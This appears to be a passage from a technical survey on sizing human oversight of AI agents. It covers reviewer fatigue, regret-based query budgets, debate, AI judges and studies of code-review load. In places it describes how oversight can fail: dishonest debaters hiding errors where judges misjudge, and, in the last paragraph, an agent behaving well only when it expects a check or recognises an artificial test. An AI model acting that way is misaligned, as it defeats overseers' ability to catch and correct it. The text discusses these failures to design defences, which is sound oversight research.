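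Turan then simulated a guard that gives each action a risk score and escalates those above a threshold to a human. The simulated human catches every dangerous action for the first $C$ reviews. After that, the chance of catching one falls by 2 percentage points with each review, down to a minimum of 20%. The table shows the share of dangerous actions that got through:

| Reviews before fatigue | Best share to escalate | Danger missed at that share | Danger missed if all are escalated |
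|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, escalating everything was less safe than letting the guard decide roughly a third of the actions alone. Each extra escalation may catch a dangerous action, but it also makes the reviewer less reliable on all later escalations.

As Turan acknowledges, this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. If the simulated reviewer never tired, escalating everything would be best. The experiment therefore can't show at what workload human reviewers' accuracy drops, how far it drops, or whether breaks restore it. The agreement score is also limited, because the personas were told to differ in risk tolerance and their disagreement partly reflects those prompts. The personas may also share blind spots that human reviewers lack, and vice versa.

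Some evidence of overload comes from real users. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session, and in 31 the prompts didn't make clear what the user was approving. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they don't give an error rate.

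Fatigue also limits how much an agent can learn in a day. Under the noise factor, $m$ answers with a random error rate of $\rho$ are worth about $m(1-2\rho)^2$ correct ones. Suppose a reviewer errs on 5% of items when answering 200 a day, on 10% at 300 a day and on 25% at 500 a day. The day's answers are then worth 162, 192 and 125 correct ones, respectively, so the filter learns less from 500 answers than from 200.

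### What to measure about an overseer

The most direct way to measure an overseer's error rate is to mix unmarked items with known answers into the normal workload. The known answers have to come from another source, such as later outcomes, specialists with more time, or defects the operator plants. At an error rate of around 10%, about 400 such items give an estimate accurate to within 3 percentage points, which puts the noise factor between 1.35 and 1.83. At an error rate of 40%, the same margin takes about 1,000 items and leaves the factor between 15 and 51, a range so wide that an operator can hardly plan with it.

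If there are no known answers, the filter's policies still give an upper limit on the reviewer's error rate, $\rho$. As long as errors are random and rarer than correct answers, every policy disagrees with the reviewer at a rate of at least $\rho$. If the best policy disagrees on 12% of a large sample, $\rho$ is at most about 12%.

Disagreement between reviewers is easy to measure but can understate how often they err. Two reviewers with independent error rates of 10% disagree on 18% of items, so an operator who observes 18% can infer the 10%. If both also share a blind spot covering 5% of the items, where they always make the same mistake, disagreement falls to 17.1%. The operator would then infer an error rate of 9.4%, although the true rate has risen to 14.5%.

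To find a reviewer's blind spots, the operator has to check each type of item separately. Five items with known answers per type are usually enough to detect a large blind spot, because a reviewer who is wrong at least half the time on a type has at most about a 3% chance of getting all five right. This works only for types the operator has thought of. A random sample of ordinary items, checked by someone more reliable, can reveal blind spots on other types.

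An operator has to measure reviewers' accuracy at the workload it intends to use. Distinguishing an error rate of 5% early in a shift from 10% at the end takes about 430 items with known answers in each period. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking how acceptance rates shift with fatigue, which doesn't require known answers. If items arrive in random order and a reviewer approves 80% of them in the morning but 95% in the evening, the reviewer's standards have changed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that overload can weaken review long before any failure gets through, so an operator without such checks may not notice the decline.

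## Turning the bounds into an oversight budget

An operator who knows how much harm mistakes do, what kind of answer the reviewers give and how often they err can work out how many reviewer hours a system needs. The calculation has six steps, shown here for the filter with a million items and 1,000 policies:

1. Choose the target. The operator accepts 10,000 more errors than the best policy makes, or 1% of the items.
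2. Find the game's class. Reviewers can label any item after the filter has decided, so low regret is possible. In a hopeless game, the operator would first have to add a way to ask.
3. Pick the bound. For answers after the decision, $\frac12 (T/R)^2\ln N$ queries are enough, which is 34,500.
4. Adjust for structure and overseer error. The reviewers err at random on 10% of items, which raises the number to 54,000. The operator has no evidence of structure that would lower it.
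5. Convert queries to reviewer hours. At 30 seconds per answer, 54,000 answers take 450 hours.
6. Check the assumptions while the system runs. The operator keeps measuring the reviewers' accuracy, the mix of items and the filter's own error rate, and recalculates when they change.

The same steps with the two-policy lower bound give only 306 answers, or about two and a half hours. To see what is realistic for its own items, the operator can run the algorithm at several query rates on past items whose correct decisions are known, with the labels hidden. This shows the regret on that stream but not in the worst case.

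Fatigue can make the figure in hours misleading. If reviewers can keep their error rate at 10% for only 300 answers a day, 54,000 answers take 180 reviewer-days, even though 450 hours is about 56 eight-hour days.

Monitoring can also go wrong because corrections hide the agent's errors. *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) calls this masking. Suppose an agent gets two thirds of its outputs right and reviewers fix 70% of its errors. Then 90% of the outputs users receive are correct. An operator who sees only that figure might cut the reviews that produce it. The operator should record each output before a reviewer changes it, and use that record to judge how much autonomy the agent can have.

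### Growing from 1 million to 100 million decisions

Suppose the filter's workload rises to 100 million items. The number of queries is proportional to $(T/R)^2$, so its growth depends on how much regret the target allows at the larger workload. At a million items, all three targets in the table allow 10,000 excess errors and require 34,500 queries. Reviewer-days are calculated assuming a 10% error rate and 300 answers a day.

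| Target | Excess errors allowed at 100 million items | Queries | Growth in queries | Reviewer-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed error rate, $R = 0.01\,T$ | 1,000,000 | 34,500 | none | 180 |
| $R = T^{2/3}$ | 215,000 | 744,000 | 22 times | 3,900 |
| $R = 10\sqrt T$ | 100,000 | 3.45 million | 100 times | 18,000 |

A fixed error rate is a suitable target when mistakes are small and their damage is spread over many people, as when support tickets are sent to the wrong department. Each misrouted ticket wastes a few minutes, and a company with 100 times as many tickets probably has more staff to deal with them. A fixed rate is a poor target when the damage accumulates in one place, such as a shared codebase or a company's legal liabilities.

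With the $T^{2/3}$ target, the average excess error falls from 1% to about 0.2%, while the share of items that people check falls from 3.5% to 0.7%. This suits an operator whose capacity to repair damage grows, but more slowly than the system. The $\sqrt T$ target lowers the average excess error to 0.1%, but people still have to check 3.5% of all items. This target makes sense when total damage matters most and the operator can afford a review team that grows with the system. If reviewers can answer before the filter acts, it takes only about 831,000 queries.

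None of the three targets keeps the total at 10,000 excess errors. The formula would require 345 million answers for that, more than three per item. Even if reviewers labelled every item, the guaranteed maximum would be about 18,600 excess errors. For irreversible mistakes, all three targets are too weak, and the operator has to limit the total risk of catastrophe instead.

### Making each query cheaper

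AI tools can reduce review time per item. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79% of surveyed developers used AI to understand proposed code changes or guide their review.

When queries have a price $c$, the best number of queries is proportional to $c^{-2/3}$. If an AI summary cuts the time per answer from 30 seconds to 10, the operator should therefore request about 2.1 times as many answers. Total reviewing time then falls by 31%, rather than the two thirds it would fall if the number of answers stayed the same, and the extra answers lower regret.

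This assumes the answers stay equally good. In the same survey, 89% of developers said they check whether AI comments on code changes are valid, which takes up some of the time saved. A summary that leaves out a flaw can also lead every reviewer to miss it, and collecting more answers would not correct that.

### Debate

Some items are too complicated for a reviewer to judge at any price. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides between them. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how much of such a debate the judge has to read. If a computation with $s$ elementary steps can answer the question, the following protocol works:

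1. One debater, Alice, writes down the result of every step.
2. The other debater, Bob, either accepts the computation or points to one step that he considers wrong.
3. The judge reads which step Bob chose, which takes $\log_2 s$ bits, and then reads Alice's result for that step and its two inputs. The judge checks only this step.

If Alice's final answer is wrong, at least one of her steps must be wrong, and Bob can point to it. He has nothing to point to if all her steps are right. The judge reads $\log_2 s + 3$ bits for a computation with $s$ steps, or 23 bits for a million steps.

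There is a nearly matching lower bound. If a judge reads $\ell$ bits, choosing each one after seeing the previous ones, the verdict can depend on at most $2^\ell$ positions in the input. The judge therefore has to read at least 20 bits if the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) shows that a constant number of human judgements is enough to check any computation of polynomial length that itself relies on human judgements at many points.

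These bounds apply to a single decision, so if the filter needs answers on 34,500 items, it still needs 34,500 debates. Debate lowers the effort per query and allows queries about items nobody could check in full.

The protocol is also sensitive to the judge's mistakes, because one step decides the whole debate. A judge who misjudges one step in 10,000 would misjudge about 100 steps in a computation of a million. A dishonest Alice can hide her error in one of them, and a dishonest Bob can point to a correct step that the judge will think is wrong. A low average error rate is therefore not enough if the debaters know which steps the judge gets wrong. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* lists fallible human judgement as an open problem. Its theorems also require AI systems that can predict human judgements very accurately.

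An honest debater may also know an argument is wrong without being able to find the flaw. A dishonest debater can exploit this with an obfuscated argument, one whose error is too hard to locate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) instead has the second debater estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be true. The honest side can then win with about as much computation as its opponent, and the human still answers only a few questions. The proof assumes that the argument is stable, meaning roughly that small errors in these estimates don't change the conclusion.

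### Replacing the overseer with an AI judge

An operator could also let a language model answer most of the queries. Its answers cost less than human ones but may be biased, so the operator still needs some human answers to correct them. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) study this approach for measuring a model's accuracy, with a language model as the judge and human answers as the true labels. They prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased method can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge.

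The standard correction method takes the judge's average score on a large sample and adds an estimate of the judge's error from a small sample with true labels. The remaining uncertainty comes from the part of the true scores that the judge's scores don't predict. If $r$ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true scores, the operator still needs at least a share $1-r^2$ of the true labels it would need without the judge. Dorner and colleagues show that $r^2$ is at most 1/2 when the judge is no better than the model.

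For example, measuring the accuracy of an agent that is right 90% of the time to within one percentage point takes about 3,460 human labels. The theorem implies that a judge of the same accuracy can't reduce this below about 1,730. If each decision has two options and the judge's errors are independent of the agent's, that judge would reduce it to about 2,110, and a judge that is right 99% of the time would reduce it to about 360. AI judges therefore help most with agents much weaker than themselves and least with the newest and strongest agents.

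In experiments on the MMLU and MT-Bench benchmarks, the savings rarely exceeded one half, and only when a leading model judged much weaker ones.

An AI judge used without human labels can rank two agents in the wrong order. Suppose the judge errs on 20% of yes-or-no questions, and both agents are right on every question the judge gets right. Agent A errs on 5% of all questions and agent B on 10%. On the questions the judge gets wrong, it marks an agent's correct answers as mistakes and its wrong answers as correct. A therefore scores 85% and B scores 90%, although A is more accurate.

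The theorem is about the accuracy of one model, not regret against 1,000 policies, so it doesn't prove that the filter needs at least 17,250 human answers. But the filter also has to estimate error rates from true labels, and an operator should have good evidence that the judge is better than the filter before planning for a larger reduction in human answers.

Correcting a suspected bias without human labels is risky too. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) gives an example with seven answers to each prompt, in which removing a judge's preference for long answers lowered the share of the top two answers that it identified from 58% to 52%, because the reference ranking also favoured detailed answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a way to build known limits on how often the judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects into the estimate.

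### Agreeing on what counts as correct

All these budgets assume that there is a correct answer for reviewers to give. When several people and AI systems have different objectives or beliefs, reaching agreement takes additional communication. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) considers $N$ agents, human and artificial, and $M$ objectives. The agents exchange messages until their estimates of each objective's value differ by at most $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Nayebi proves a lower bound on this communication, showing that once there are enough objectives or agents, the overhead is unavoidable even if all agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power.

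An upper bound comes from an earlier version, Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*. For one person, one AI system and one objective, perfectly rational agents need on the order of

$$D + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}$$

messages, where $D$ is the number of states the task can be in. A task described by 20 yes-or-no facts has about a million states, so $D$ is far larger than the other term for $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$, which is 10,000. If both sides start with the same beliefs, an earlier result by Scott Aaronson removes $D$ altogether, and order $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ messages are enough. That is 1,000 in this example, ignoring constants.

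These results and regret bounds measure different things, so neither can replace the other. Nayebi's bound counts messages until the parties agree, with no horizon or losses, and the parties may agree on a wrong estimate. A filter can have low regret without sharing its reviewers' beliefs, as long as it makes the decisions they would make. In a budget, the effort of reaching agreement belongs under choosing the target. An operator can reduce that effort by limiting the number of objectives and the number of people who set the reviewers' guidelines.

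Nayebi also argues that oversight should concentrate on safety-critical cases, because agents trained on limited samples see too few of the rare states where losses are high. For example, if the filter's 34,500 queries are spread evenly over a million items, a category that makes up one item in 10,000 receives only three or four. An operator who worries about such a category should give it a separate budget with its own target.

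### Review load in practice

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a software company asked its engineers to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests (proposed code changes) grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load per reviewer doubled.

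The company closed the gap mostly with automated review. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviews also became less detailed, with the share of pull requests that had a human review with a written comment falling from 39% to 21%.

These shares imply that the number of pull requests with a human review grew about 2.4 times, and the number with a written comment about 1.7 times. With 3.1 times as many decisions, an agent would need no more queries for a fixed error rate, 2.1 times as many queries for regret of order $T^{2/3}$, and 3.1 times as many for regret of order $\sqrt T$. So the growth in human review was not obviously too slow. But the theory assumes that queries are random and answers are informative, and an approval without comment may mean that the reviewer hardly looked.

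Code quality did not visibly suffer. Developers later reversed about the same share of changes, and authors were no more likely to fix bugs than to add features in the weeks after an AI-written change. He and colleagues point out that these measures miss many defects and give little indication of how maintainable the code is.

Open-source projects show a similar tendency. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI research code from 224 organizations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with traces, a gap that disappeared after weighting by contributor. But among contributors the paper classes as "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

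Most such reviews exist to correct single outputs, not to teach the agent, and this needs a different calculation. If an agent gets a share $a$ of its outputs right and reviewers fix a share $f$ of the errors in the outputs they see, Azevedo's formula for reaching a quality of $p$ is

$$\text{share to review} \;\ge\; \frac{p-a}{(1-a)\,f}.$$

For $a = 0.55$, $f = 0.65$ and $p = 0.80$, reviewers have to see 85% of all outputs. The share doesn't fall as the stream gets longer, so the number of reviews grows in proportion to $T$ unless the agent improves.

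The formula treats all outputs alike, but an agent that can tell which of its outputs are likely to be wrong can send those to reviewers. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps. The team gave 16 AI systems 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient developed kidney damage within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system stated its confidence, and cases below a threshold counted as going to a clinician. The team chose each threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. A system qualified if the team could be 95% confident that at least 76% of final answers were correct.

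| System | Correct without review | Cases sent to review | Estimated final reliability | Qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 84.3% | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | no |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | only with full review |

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate on their own, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more human reviews because its confidence predicted its mistakes less well. If cases had been sent for review at random, reaching the reliability in the table would have required reviewing roughly 75% of cases for Claude Sonnet 5 and 58% for GPT-5.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated only five different confidence values, so no threshold short of full review met the team's target.

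No clinician reviewed these cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, which caps the whole system's reliability at 90%. To meet a reliability target of 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of cases to review. Chatrath and colleagues recommend testing a system again after any material change to the agent, its tools or the mix of cases. If only the target or the price of a review changes, recalculating from the existing results is enough.

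A threshold chosen in advance can't adapt to new kinds of questions. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) studies a system that keeps learning while it checks a language model's answers. The system has several cheap AI verifiers and one expensive source of correct verdicts. For each answer, it picks a verifier using exponential weights. The verifier accepts the answer if the score is high and rejects it if the score is low. If the score falls in between, the system asks the expensive source. It also audits a few of the confident verdicts at random.

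Hajihashemi and Shen prove that the rates of wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers approach chosen limits, and that regret against the best single verifier is sublinear. On mathematics, logic and factual questions, their system was more accurate and cheaper than any single verifier. But the guarantee doesn't limit the number of expensive checks. If all the verifiers are poor, the system has to widen the range of scores that trigger one.

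### Objections to budgeting with these bounds

The bounds may be too high to use as forecasts, because real items don't come from an adversary, and an operator who hires reviewers for the hardest stream may waste money. But the hard stream in the two-policy proof requires only two policies with nearly equal error rates, which is common among good candidates. When the stream is easier, algorithms like the one by Castro and colleagues can query less often while keeping a worst-case guarantee on regret. An operator can therefore budget for the worst case and release reviewers as the query rate falls.

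A guarantee that holds for every possible stream doesn't always require excessive caution either. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes an agent that becomes more cautious after each violation and slightly less cautious after each safe round. With a target of 5%, one violation raises the caution level by the same amount that 19 safe rounds lower it, so the long-run rate of violations can't stay above one in 20. This holds for any sequence of situations, even an adversarial one, if a sufficiently cautious agent falls back on a safe default such as doing nothing. In tests on coding tasks and text-based games, violation rates were close to the targets. But the method requires feedback after every round on whether a violation occurred, so it saves human answers only where software can detect violations.

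The constants are also unknown, which is a more practical problem. For the filter's 1% target, the proven upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about 176, which is too wide a gap for planning staff. The growth factors are more reliable, because the constants cancel when an operator compares two horizons. A team that knows from experience how many answers a $T^{2/3}$ target takes at a million items can expect to need about 22 times as many at 100 million, if the items remain similar.

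They may not remain similar, and the best policy may change with them. Regret against a single fixed policy is then a poor target. With ten equal periods and a different best policy in each, reaching the same average error takes about 345,000 answers instead of 34,500. An operator who expects such changes can set a separate budget for each period and use the audits to detect when a new period begins.

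Long tasks raise a harder problem because an agent's rounds are not separate items. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to analyse 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The median error entered 18% of the way through a run, and the median gap before the failure became visible was another 67% of the run. A query about the last step would therefore often come too late. The best remedy is to count a whole task as one round and have the reviewer judge the complete record. Error rates per step can also mislead, since an agent with an independent 1% chance of error at each step completes fewer than half of its 69-step tasks without an error.

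Finally, an agent might behave well only when it expects a check. If it can tell which rounds the overseer will look at, the answers are the same whatever it does in the other rounds, and the game is hopeless. The operator can prevent this by choosing the rounds at random after the agent has acted, using a random number generator the agent can't observe. If reviewers check 1% of rounds this way, an agent that misbehaves in 300 rounds has only a 5% chance that none of those rounds is checked. If reviewers recognise misbehaviour only half the time, its chance of going undetected falls to 5% only after 600 cases. The agent must not be able to alter its records, and the checks have to cover real work, since an agent may recognise an artificial test. Checks after the fact can't stop the first harmful action, so irreversible actions still need approval in advance.
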